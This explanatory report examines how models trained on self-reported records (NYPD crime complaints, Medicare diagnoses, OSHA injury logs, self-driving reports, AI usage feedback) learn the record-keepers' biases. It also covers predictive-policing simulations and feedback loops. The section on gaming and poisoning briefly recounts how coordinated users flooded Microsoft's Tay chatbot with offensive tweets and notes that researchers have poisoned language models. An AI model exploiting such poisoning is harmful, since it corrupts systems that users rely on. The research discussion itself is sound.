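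Chohlas-Wood and Levine don't address the problem either. The appendices to their paper contain the formulas for the features and the method for training the decision trees, but nothing on the accuracy of the complaints. The department's auditors already measured classification errors, so the developers could have reported an error rate for each type of crime or tested how missing thefts affected the models. In 2019 Griffard found no sign that anyone outside the department had independently assessed Patternizr, and nobody appears to have since published a measurement of how downgrading affected it.

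## What does a model learn from records that have been altered?

A model trained on crime records learns how often crimes enter the records. That depends on how many crimes happen and on what share of them the police record correctly, and it is impossible to separate the two from the records alone. If the same share of crimes is missing everywhere, the model can still rank places in the right order. If a larger share is missing where someone benefits from a low count, the ranking can be wrong, and training on more records of the same kind makes the model more confident in the ranking without correcting it.

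### One count, many explanations

The relationship is a simple multiplication:

recorded rate = true rate × recording rate

Suppose area A has 120 burglaries in a year and the police record 75% of them, while area B has 100 and the police record 95%. The police therefore record 90 burglaries in A and 95 in B. A model that forecasts burglaries from these records ranks B first, although A had 20% more. If the police keep recording at these rates, next year's records will again show about 90 and 95. A developer who tests the forecasts against those held-out records will conclude that the model is right.

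The figure of 90 isn't enough to work out how many burglaries A really had. There could have been 90 with a recording rate of 100%, 100 with a rate of 90%, 120 with a rate of 75% or 180 with a rate of 50%. A better algorithm can't determine which is right, because the number of burglaries and the recording rate are both unknown. That requires evidence from outside the records, such as a survey of victims.

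Comparing similar areas doesn't solve the problem either. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a way to find areas whose records differ from those of similar areas, but cautions that such a difference is not an estimate of missing crime. If the same share of burglaries were missing from the records of all the similar areas, those records would match each other and still be wrong.

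The records put B ahead only because its recording rate is more than 1.2 times A's. If both areas had a recording rate of 80%, the records would show 96 for A and 80 for B, which is the right order. Small differences in recording rates also rarely change the order. If one precinct loses 5% of its burglaries and its neighbour loses none, they swap places only if the first had no more than about 5% more burglaries than the second. At the error rates that New York's auditors found, most rankings of precincts would therefore stay the same, unless the losses were concentrated in a few precincts.

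Some simulations don't model uneven recording. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models policing in Baltimore, gives every neighbourhood the same probability that a crime is reported, and lists this among its limitations. A simulation with equal reporting rates can't show how uneven recording would change a ranking.

### Crimes that victims don't report

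The recording rate depends on whether someone reports the crime and whether the police record it under the right heading. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a 2018 federal report that put the share of American robberies reported to the police at 63%. If the police recorded 95% of the reported robberies correctly, the overall recording rate would be about 60%, and most of the missing robberies would be ones that nobody reported.

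*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives an example from Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes at all. Both groups would look safer in the records than they were. An audit of the police could find the rejected reports but not the crimes that nobody reported. The paper nevertheless treats non-reporting and rejection as one step, because separate figures proved almost impossible to get from a local police force.

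*Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) points out that recording rates also change over time, for reasons that are often hard to measure. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates crime policy in Bolivia, therefore counts simulated crimes and reports separately. A reform that increases trust in the police can lead to more reports while crime stays the same, and a model trained only on the reports would count that increase as a rise in crime.

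Akpinar and colleagues measured how uneven crime reporting affects a forecast. They started from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across the city's 19 urban districts, between 5% and 18% of people had been victims of a crime in the previous six months, and between 13% and 33% of victims had reported it. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match these figures, then deleted the unreported ones.

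One copy of a forecasting model learned from all the crimes, and another learned from the reported crimes only. The model resembled the one PredPol sold to police departments. Each day it chose the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts as "hot spots" for patrols.

Usaquén had the highest rate of victimisation in the city and the lowest rate of reporting. The copy of the model trained on reported crimes gave it only 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126.1% of the number it should have had. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed an average of 2.7 times as much actual crime as a square in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

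The copy trained on all the crimes chose about the right number of hot spots in each district, so the missing reports caused the errors. A much simpler model that averaged each square's recent crimes made similar mistakes. Patrols had no effect on crime or reporting in the simulation, so the errors did not come from a feedback loop.

The size of the effect in Bogotá doesn't apply to New York. The highest district reporting rate in Bogotá was 2.5 times the lowest, a far wider gap than New York's citywide shortfall of about 5% would suggest. Even a survey as detailed as Bogotá's would not fully correct the forecasts. When Akpinar and colleagues divided each forecast by the district's reporting rate, they got closer to the right number of hot spots in each district but often chose the wrong squares.

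### Random error and interested error

Machine learning researchers have good methods for handling labels that are wrong at random. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied labels whose chance of being wrong depends only on the true answer. They proved that a learner who knows the error rates can correct for them.

Suppose police staff misfile 10% of grand larcenies as petit larcenies, choosing them at random, and never make the opposite mistake. A model trained to classify thefts will normally predict "grand" if more than half of similar thefts have that label. But if half of a group of thefts are really grand larcenies, only 45% will have the label, so the developer should lower the cut-off from 50% to 45%. In general, if *a* is the share of grand larcenies misfiled as petit and *b* is the share of petit larcenies misfiled as grand, the right cut-off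 is (1 − *a* + *b*)/2.

With this correction and enough records, a flexible model comes close to the best answers it could have given with accurate labels. It needs more records as *a* + *b* approaches 1, the point at which the labels carry no information. In one experiment on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong. They could measure this accuracy because they had corrupted the labels themselves and still had the originals, which a police department does not have.

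Downgrading depends on how easily an officer can undervalue the goods and on who gains from a lower count, so the error it produces isn't random. This can be called interested error.

Suppose that in one precinct 90% of laptop thefts are really grand larcenies, and staff record half of those as petit larcenies. The records then show 45% of laptop thefts as grand. With 100 records, a model's estimate will usually be within 10 percentage points of 45%, and with 10,000 it will usually be within one point. The extra records make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct it towards the true 90%. The model will predict "petit" for a typical laptop theft, which is wrong nine times out of ten.

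A citywide correction would not fix this. Suppose the city has ten precincts with equal numbers of grand larcenies, all of them laptop thefts, and the other nine label everything correctly. The average error rate is 5%, so the formula gives a cut-off of 47.5%, and this precinct's 45% still falls below it. The right cut-off for this precinct is 25%, but calculating it requires knowing that its staff misfile half of their grand larcenies. Nobody can learn that from the labels, because an honest precinct where only 45% of stolen laptops were worth more than $1,000 would produce the same ones.

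Errors that serve the organisation's interests can be corrected in principle, but only by someone who knows how the error rate varies between cases. That knowledge has to come from outside the records.

The inputs to a model can be wrong too. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, pointed out that health data measure both outcomes and predictors imperfectly, so models can reproduce or magnify errors in human judgement. For example, a disease appears in a patient's record only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor looks for it. A model trained to predict diagnoses can therefore score well partly by learning who sees doctors often. Similarly, a model trained to predict recorded grand larcenies can score well partly by learning which precincts record them honestly.

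### A simulation of downgrading

Brantingham, in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), simulated downgrading directly. He used the type of model that PredPol's founders, himself included, had tested in Los Angeles. It assumes that each place has a steady background rate of crime, and that every crime briefly makes another one nearby more likely, as when a burglar returns to the same street. The rate of crime at time *t* is

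λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier crimes, at times *tᵢ*. Each crime leads to θ repeat crimes on average, and ω is how quickly the effect fades.

Brantingham generated a series of 620 crimes from known parameter values. He then deleted between 2% and 20% of the crimes at random, to represent downgrading, and estimated the parameters again from the rest. The estimated background rate fell in a straight line as he deleted more crimes. But as long as he deleted less than 20%, the average estimates, with one exception, stayed within the range that chance alone produced in complete data. He concluded that downgrading would be hard to distinguish from natural variation unless it affected perhaps a fifth of the records or more.

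This is good evidence that nobody could spot modest downgrading by looking at one area's estimates, but not that the downgrading is harmless. Chance can push an estimate up or down, whereas downgrading mostly pushes it down. Chance also matters less as records accumulate. If crimes happened independently, a count of 600 would typically vary by about 4% and a count of 60,000 by about 0.4%, but downgrading that removed 5% of crimes would lower both counts by 5%.

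The effect of downgrading on patrols depends on how close an area is to the cut-off. Brantingham noted that if police patrol the 20 places with the highest forecasts, a place at the top of the list would need a great deal of downgrading to drop out, while a place ranked twentieth might need very little. Places near the cut-off also move on and off the list by chance, which makes the effect of downgrading harder to see.

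He acknowledged that deleting crimes at random was not particularly realistic, and that the results might be quite different if downgrading mainly affected clusters of crimes. He also did not set out to study deliberate undercounting, and he supposed that police had the same incentive to undercount in every community. If that incentive had the same effect everywhere, rankings would not change. But Washington's investigators found that downgrading varied between districts under the same chief, so a realistic simulation would have to vary it too.

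### Gaming, poisoning and forecasts that change the outcome

Three established ideas in machine learning resemble the problem of altered records. In strategic classification, people change their own features to get a better decision from a model that is already in use. For instance, a loan applicant might pay off a credit card just before applying because the lender's model rewards low balances.

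In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples to damage a model. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from messages on Twitter. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to flood it with offensive tweets, and Microsoft suspended Tay's account within a day. Researchers have also poisoned language models in experiments.

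Performative prediction occurs when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts, which can happen without anyone being dishonest. If an app tells drivers that a road will be clear, so many may take it that it becomes jammed. If a forecast of burglaries brings a patrol that deters the burglars, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

New York officers who downgraded crimes altered training data, as an attacker does in data poisoning. But they did not intend to damage a model, and many downgraded crimes before Patternizr existed.

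A closer match is *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a theoretical paper in which someone holds a private dataset and chooses what to report about it before a model learns from the report. The developer can't check the report, but can consider that person's interests when deciding what to believe. The paper assumes that misreporting carries no penalty. In a police department it carries some risk, since auditors may notice and commanders have lost their posts over it. The person in the paper also wants to influence the model, whereas the officers did not.

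A developer who doesn't know how many police reports officers altered can still infer the likely direction of the error, though not its size. CompStat is meant to reduce crime, so the records probably have more missing index crimes than invented ones.

### When forecasts direct the patrols

In a feedback loop, a model's output changes the records it is later trained on. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from people's searches, and its estimates were consistently too high from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people attribute this to Google's search suggestions, which prompted flu-related searches from people who didn't have flu.

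In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) showed mathematically how such a loop could arise. They imagined one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, with red balls for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same colour. The mix of balls is the model's estimate of where crime happens.

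When both areas have the same crime rate, the urn's final mix depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws, so it may not be an even split. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every possible final split is equally likely.

Even a slight difference between the areas sends all the patrols to one of them in the long run. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get about 52% of the patrols, but it eventually gets all of them. Visits to B add more balls on average, and those balls lead to more visits, so the model counts B's small lead repeatedly.

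Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where the officer is, which weakens the loop. It no longer runs away, but it still distorts the result. Ensign and colleagues also derived a formula for this case. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, and the rates are 10% in area A and 11% in the other area, area A ends up with 46.4% of the patrols when it should have 47.6%. With rates of 10% and 30%, it gets about 18% when it should have 25%.

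These results assume that reports and discoveries match the true crime rates. The same formula can show what happens if they don't. In the earlier example, area A has 120 burglaries and a recording rate of 75%, and area B has 100 burglaries and a recording rate of 95%. Suppose these rates apply both to burglaries that residents report and to those that officers discover.

| What goes into the records | Area A's share of patrols |
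|---|---|
| All burglaries, with no feedback loop | 54.5% |
| Recorded burglaries, with no feedback loop | 48.6% |
| Recorded burglaries, with reports and discoveries weighted equally | 48.0% |
| Recorded burglaries, from patrol discoveries only | 0% |

When residents' reports have half the weight, altered records cause nearly all of the error, and the feedback loop adds about half a percentage point. When only discoveries count, the altered records give B, the area with less crime, a small lead, and the loop increases it until every patrol goes to B.

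Ensign and colleagues also found a way to stop the loop, by discarding more of the discovered crimes from areas that police patrol more often. In this example, it would bring A's share back to 48.6%, still well below 54.5%. They acknowledged that it might not work if the records didn't follow true crime rates.

CompStat could also create the opposite feedback loop, which would hide a growing problem instead of exaggerating a small one. A high forecast might increase the pressure on a precinct's commander, whose officers might then record more burglaries as trespass. The next forecast would be lower, and patrols would move elsewhere. There is no direct evidence that this has happened.

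### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac looked for a feedback loop using police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national survey of drug use with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two groups of neighbourhoods, with largely non-white and low-income residents, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

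Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records for each day of 2011. It mostly chose places that were already overrepresented in the records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. When Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, its predictions placed most crime in the already chosen places with increasing confidence. The 20% was an assumption, so the test shows how a feedback loop would develop but not whether Oakland had one.

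PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime, and that it used crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included reports that had not led to an arrest. She argued more broadly that any source of crime data is likely to be uneven, because police attention and residents' willingness to report vary between neighbourhoods.

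The Bogotá simulation supports her broader argument. But drug crime is an extreme case, because police record it mainly where they look for it, whereas most burglary records begin with a victim's call. The Oakland figures are therefore a poor guide to how uneven burglary records are.

### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol's founders answered the concern about bias with data from real patrols. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. They were trying to prevent burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a police analyst on others, in random order, and the officers did not know that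 there were two methods.

The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days using the algorithm's boxes and days using the analysts' boxes. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes, but those boxes also had more recorded crime. Arrests per recorded crime did not differ significantly in North Hollywood and Southwest, but in Foothill they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5% against 14.9% in the analysts'. Total arrests across each division stayed the same or fell slightly.

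The study by Brantingham and colleagues gives stronger evidence than a simulation does about what officers do with a forecast. It suggests that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not make arrests more racially unequal. They limited their conclusion to forecasts based on a few types of reported crime and warned that forecasts based on arrests might be worse. Two of the three researchers disclosed that they were directors of PredPol.

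The trial can't show whether the crime records were accurate. The analysts presumably relied on the same records as the algorithm, so if officers had failed to record burglaries in one neighbourhood, both sets of maps could have underestimated burglary there. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes doesn't help, because that calculation would omit the same burglaries. Brantingham and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests were biased under both methods.

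The trial was also unsuited to finding a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts alternated within each division, so crimes recorded on one's days became part of the history available to the other. No division's trial lasted more than eight months. To detect a loop, researchers would need to leave some divisions on each method for years and compare the police records with a separate measure of crime, such as a survey of victims.

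## Where else do models learn from records kept by the party being measured?

Private health insurers in the United States record more illness than traditional Medicare would for similar patients. Employers leave many injuries out of the logs that regulators use to choose workplaces for inspection. In both cases the error usually favours whoever keeps the record. Self-driving car companies also report their own failures, but there is less evidence that they distort these reports, and no clear example of a model trained on them.

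New York's case combines four conditions:

- The measured organisation writes the record.
- It gains from what the record contains or leaves out.
- Someone uses the record to train or test a model.
- No independent source checks the record.

When the party being measured gains from altering its records, the errors lean in one direction, and a developer can't measure them without an independent check. New York's auditors provided a partial check, but they worked for the police department. Developers can look for the same two conditions, a gain from altering the record and the lack of an independent check, in any operational record, including the logs of a general-purpose AI system.

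### Insurers and diagnoses

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. The government mostly pays doctors and hospitals for each service in traditional Medicare, but in Medicare Advantage it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each person. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reviews the private plans every year. Its 2026 review, *The Medicare Advantage program*, put enrolment at about 35 million in 2025 and projected payments of $615 billion for 2026.

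Medicare adjusts its payment to insurers for each enrollee by a risk score, because a flat payment would give insurers good reason to avoid sick people. A formula calculates the score from the person's recorded diagnoses and other facts such as age. If the base payment is $14,000 a year, a diagnosis that adds 0.1 to the score raises the payment by about $1,400. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to list every condition, because diagnoses don't affect most of their payments.

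Economists call the extra coding of diagnoses "upcoding", but not all of it is false. An insurer may record a real case of diabetes that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have left out, or it may submit a fraudulent diagnosis. MedPAC considers it impossible in many cases to tell these causes apart with the available data.

In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated that people in private Medicare plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. Coding was more intensive where the insurer and the medical practice were more closely integrated. That makes sense, since doctors write most diagnoses but the insurer receives the risk-adjusted payment.

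Newer official estimates are similar. MedPAC found that coding made the risk scores of private plans' members about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and projected a gap of 10% for 2026. The law requires the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, to cut the private plans' scores by at least 5.9%, and CMS has never cut them by more. After that cut, scores would still be about 4% too high in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion.

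The gap is shrinking mainly because CMS changed the formula. Between 2024 and 2026 it phased in a version called V28, designed to reduce the effect of coding differences on payments. MedPAC estimates that this lowered the gap by 2.9 percentage points in each year. The effect of upcoding therefore depends on both the diagnoses insurers record and how the formula uses them.

Buck (2026) disputes these figures in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage. The memo cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at 1.5% to 2%. If that is the difference left after the statutory cut, it is about half of MedPAC's 4%. If it is the difference before the cut, CMS already takes back more than insurers gain from coding.

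The Schaeffer Center, a health policy centre at the University of Southern California, described the criticism of MedPAC as an advocacy campaign. It also distinguished upcoding from favourable selection, in which people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. MedPAC attributes $57 billion of the $76 billion in overpayments it reports for 2026 to favourable selection, so the total is a poor measure of upcoding.

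### What a model learns from the codes

The payment formula is a statistical model. CMS fits it to records from traditional Medicare, where a diagnosis has little effect on most payments, and then applies it to diagnoses from insurers that are paid more when they add diagnoses. Upcoding therefore distorts the formula's inputs rather than its training data, as when a loan applicant adjusts their finances to suit a lender's model.

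Training a model on the insurers' own records would create a different problem, because extra diagnoses would distort its cost predictions. Suppose 100 patients have serious heart failure and each costs $10,000 a year more than average. The insurer also records heart failure for 50 people with mild signs of it, who each cost $1,000 more. The average extra cost of a patient with the diagnosis is then $7,000. A model given only the diagnosis would predict that amount for everyone who has it, which is too little for the seriously ill and too much for the others. If a hospital used those predictions to decide who needed extra care, it would underestimate the needs of its sickest patients.

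A model trained on records from several insurers can also be wrong about which patients are sicker. MedPAC found eight organisations whose coding in 2024 raised risk scores by more than 20% on average, while 16% of enrollees were in plans whose coding raised scores by less than the 5.9% that CMS cuts from them. A model that counts diagnoses would tend to rate patients as sicker if their insurer coded more heavily, even if their health was the same.

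Recording more diagnoses can also improve a model. If doctors in traditional Medicare leave out real cases of diabetes, a model trained to detect diabetes might learn more from the records of an insurer that includes them. The comparison with traditional Medicare shows how much the two sets of records differ on average, but not which diagnoses are true. MedPAC also found that insurers' records of the care they provided are incomplete, which makes it harder to check a diagnosis against treatment.

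### Employers' injury logs

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many employers to log work-related injuries and illnesses. Some must also send OSHA a yearly summary, Form 300A. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) explains how the agency uses these summaries to choose workplaces for inspection. The directive took effect in May 2025 for two years and covers non-construction workplaces with at least 20 employees.

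OSHA ranks workplaces by their DART rate, the number of injuries that lead to days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job, per 100 full-time workers. It lists workplaces for inspection if their rates are high or have kept rising. It also draws a random sample of workplaces that reported low rates, to check the data, and another of workplaces that sent nothing, to discourage employers from withholding their figures to avoid inspection.

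An employer that omits injuries can therefore lower its risk of inspection. Insurance Journal (2008) described a report for a congressional hearing that listed other benefits of underreporting, including lower insurance premiums and a better chance of winning government contracts and bonuses. Claims Journal's *OSHA Should Improve Safety Checks* (2009) covered an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some health providers told the GAO that companies had pressed them to withhold treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded. The GAO also found that OSHA's inspectors often didn't interview workers to check the logs.

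The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) runs a national injury survey that relies on the same logs. To estimate how many injuries the survey misses, researchers have compared it with claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. BLS's *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* reports that their estimates ranged from 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the state and the method, while other research found a smaller undercount.

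Compensation claims provide an outside check, but they also miss injuries. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study of six states, where the BLS survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that caused lost working time and the compensation systems missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 injuries appeared in neither.

Some injuries are missing from employers' records because workers never reported them. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of such workers. *New Study Points to Significant Underreporting of Injuries* (Robinson, 2014) described research in which up to 90% of employers broke the recordkeeping rules and 38% under-reported injuries. Some of those employers may have misunderstood the rules.

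The recording rate also varies with workplace size. BLS's *Percentage of claims reported in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* shows that workplaces with 11 to 49 employees reported 61% of compensation claims to the survey, compared with 86% at workplaces with 1,000 or more. If both groups had the same true injury rate, the large workplaces would appear about 40% more dangerous.

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) estimated that OSHA received injury summaries for 2018 from only 46% of the 459,000 workplaces that should have sent them. OSHA has since sent more reminders and increased its citations for not reporting from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022. It has also begun to publish much more detailed injury records, according to the American Public Health Association, but employers still write those records.

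### Choosing inspections with machine learning

Under its directive, OSHA ranks workplaces by their reported rates, without a learned model. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, tested whether OSHA could choose better with machine learning. They studied an earlier version of the programme, in which OSHA assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

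The researchers trained one model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. On past data, sending inspectors where the second model expected the largest reduction would have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's method. Sending them where the first model expected the most injuries would have done nearly as well. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, estimates the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

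Employers' reports supplied many of the models' inputs, including injury rates from the previous three years. They also supplied the injury counts used to train and test the models. The models' predictions of how many injuries would occur without an inspection explained 68% of the variation in injury counts across held-out workplaces. This is a good result, but it measures agreement with what employers reported.

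Johnson and colleagues took this problem seriously and gave several reasons to trust the data:

- They counted only injuries that caused days away from work, which employers report more reliably than minor ones.
- A comparison with compensation claims for 2003 found no systematic under-reporting to OSHA's data collection.
- OSHA's audits of the employers' submissions had found little misreporting.
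- Injury rates did not bunch just below the cut-off for the inspection list, although crossing it raised the chance of inspection by about 31 percentage points.

The comparison with compensation claims is the best of these because it uses a source outside the employer's log. The audits compared submissions with the log, so they could miss an injury that nobody had logged. The lack of bunching is good evidence that employers weren't adjusting their figures to stay just under the cut-off. That would have been difficult, because OSHA usually changed the cut-off each year and applied it to rates from two years earlier. But an employer that hid injuries to reduce its premiums would have no reason to aim just below the cut-off.

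Inspections can also change how honestly an employer reports. Suppose a factory has 10 serious injuries a year and records six. After an inspection, it has nine and records all nine. The inspection prevented an injury, but recorded injuries rose by three. A model trained to find where inspections reduce reported injuries would learn to give low priority to factories like this one and to favour those that respond to an inspection by hiding more injuries.

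Johnson and colleagues recognised that inspections could increase or decrease reporting. When they excluded workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for poor recordkeeping, the estimated effect of being assigned an inspection grew slightly, from a reduction of about 3.5% to about 4%. The average result therefore doesn't depend on those workplaces. The check doesn't show whether the models chose the right individual sites, and it can't exclude employers whose poor records OSHA never noticed.

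### Self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which its *Final Statement of Reasons* describes as any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. The number therefore depended partly on a company's own choices. A company that tested on crowded streets and told its drivers to take over whenever they had a doubt could report ten times as many disengagements per mile as one that tested on quiet roads and told its drivers to wait, even if the first company had better software.

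The DMV dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on April 28, 2026, some of which took effect immediately and others later. The rules require companies to report system failures, hard braking, miles travelled and immobilised driverless cars, and they expand collision reporting.

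A test driver's takeover counts as a system failure only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Stakeholders had asked for this narrower definition to avoid what they considered burdensome reporting. It removes many trivial reports but leaves more to the company's judgement. If a driver brakes because the car is passing too close to a cyclist, and no part has malfunctioned, the company might call the takeover a precaution and leave it out. Hard braking and miles travelled leave less room for interpretation because the car's instruments can measure both.

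Companies have a strong reason to worry about what they report. The DMV revoked Pony.AI's permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021, according to a report that the California State Assembly quoted. A crash is harder to hide than a disengagement because it often leaves damage and witnesses, but the company still writes its own account. In 2024 Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report, which left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. This single case doesn't show that the practice is common.

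California has added one source that companies don't control. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, police officers have been able since July 1, 2026 to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they see a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. These notices can reveal an incident that a company left out, but only if an officer saw it.

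The hardest condition to establish here is that someone trains or tests a model on the records. Companies train their driving software on detailed recordings from the cars, which are separate from their reports to regulators. They need the recordings to be accurate because errors would make the software worse. Distortion in the reports would matter to an insurer or researcher who used them in a model to predict which cars were dangerous. The model could also wrongly show an improvement in safety after California's change of definition, because most takeovers that companies used to report no longer count.

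### Errors in different directions

| Record | Used to train or test a model? | Outside check | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police complaints | Yes, by Patternizr's developers | Victim surveys and other agencies' records, for some crimes | Too few serious crimes |
| Insurers' diagnoses | Yes, as inputs to the payment formula | Traditional Medicare, for the average only | Too much illness |
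| Employers' injury logs | Yes, in research on inspections | Compensation claims, which are also incomplete | Too few injuries |
| Self-driving reports | No clear example | Police notices and crash witnesses | Probably too few failures |

A correction that suits one of these records can make another worse. If police record 95 of every 100 grand larcenies correctly, dividing the count by 0.95 restores the total. Insurers' risk scores are too high, so dividing them by 0.95 would increase the error. Extra diagnoses and missing injuries also need different kinds of correction, because an insurer's extra diagnosis can be compared with the patient's chart, but an injury that an employer never logged has no entry to check.

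Even within one field, a uniform correction is unfair to some record-keepers. CMS cuts every private Medicare plan's scores by the same 5.9%. A plan whose coding raises its scores by 3% ends up with scores about 3% too low, while one whose coding raises them by 20% still has scores about 13% too high, so the plan that exaggerated most still gains.

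## Can deployers shape what an AI system learns from its logs?

Deployers can influence some of what an AI system learns, mainly through how their staff rate its answers and record whether it finished a task. They have less control over these records than a New York precinct has over its crime reports. Three large providers exclude business customers' data from training by default, and a provider's own servers usually record what its system did. Neither the companies' published accounts nor the leading studies of tampered training data describe a deployer distorting records for its own benefit, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders could rarely see it.

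A provider develops an AI system, and a deployer uses it. The NYPD was both the provider and the deployer of Patternizr. A phone company that answers its customers with a chatbot built on another company's model is only a deployer.

### What flows back from use to training

ChatGPT and similar assistants run on language models, which learn to produce text by predicting what comes next in a large collection of documents. Providers then train the models further, partly on records of how people use them. These records include conversations, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and whether programmers accepted suggested code. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also leave records of the files they edited and the commands they ran.

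The type of account determines whose records a provider uses. Three companies set out their rules in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the assistant Claude, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes the coding assistant Copilot.

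| Provider | Personal accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used unless the person opts out | Excluded unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Used if the person allows it | Excluded by default, but Anthropic may use conversations that staff rate or report |
| GitHub Copilot | Used since April 24, 2026, unless the person opts out | Excluded |

According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may also use conversations from personal accounts that the user rates or that its systems flag for safety review, even if the user has not agreed to training.

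GitHub collects the suggestions that programmers accept or modify, the ratings they give, the surrounding code and their file names. Before it used customers' data, it trained models on records from Microsoft employees and found that programmers accepted more of the resulting suggestions.

An organisation's records reach a general-purpose model mainly through exceptions such as user feedback and voluntary data sharing. When an employee of an Anthropic business customer rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The customer's administrators can switch the rating buttons off. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes another route, in which an eligible organisation agrees to give Anthropic its sessions from Claude Code, a coding agent.

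Failure reports can also become training data. For example, Anthropic may train on the conversation behind a bug report. None of the three companies' policies mentions training on the formal incident reports that organisations send to regulators.

### Learning from accepted code

The code editor Cursor shows how quickly usage records can change a model. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 the system was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

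Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how Cursor trained the model on these decisions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

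0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward was more complicated and accounted for the size of the suggestion.

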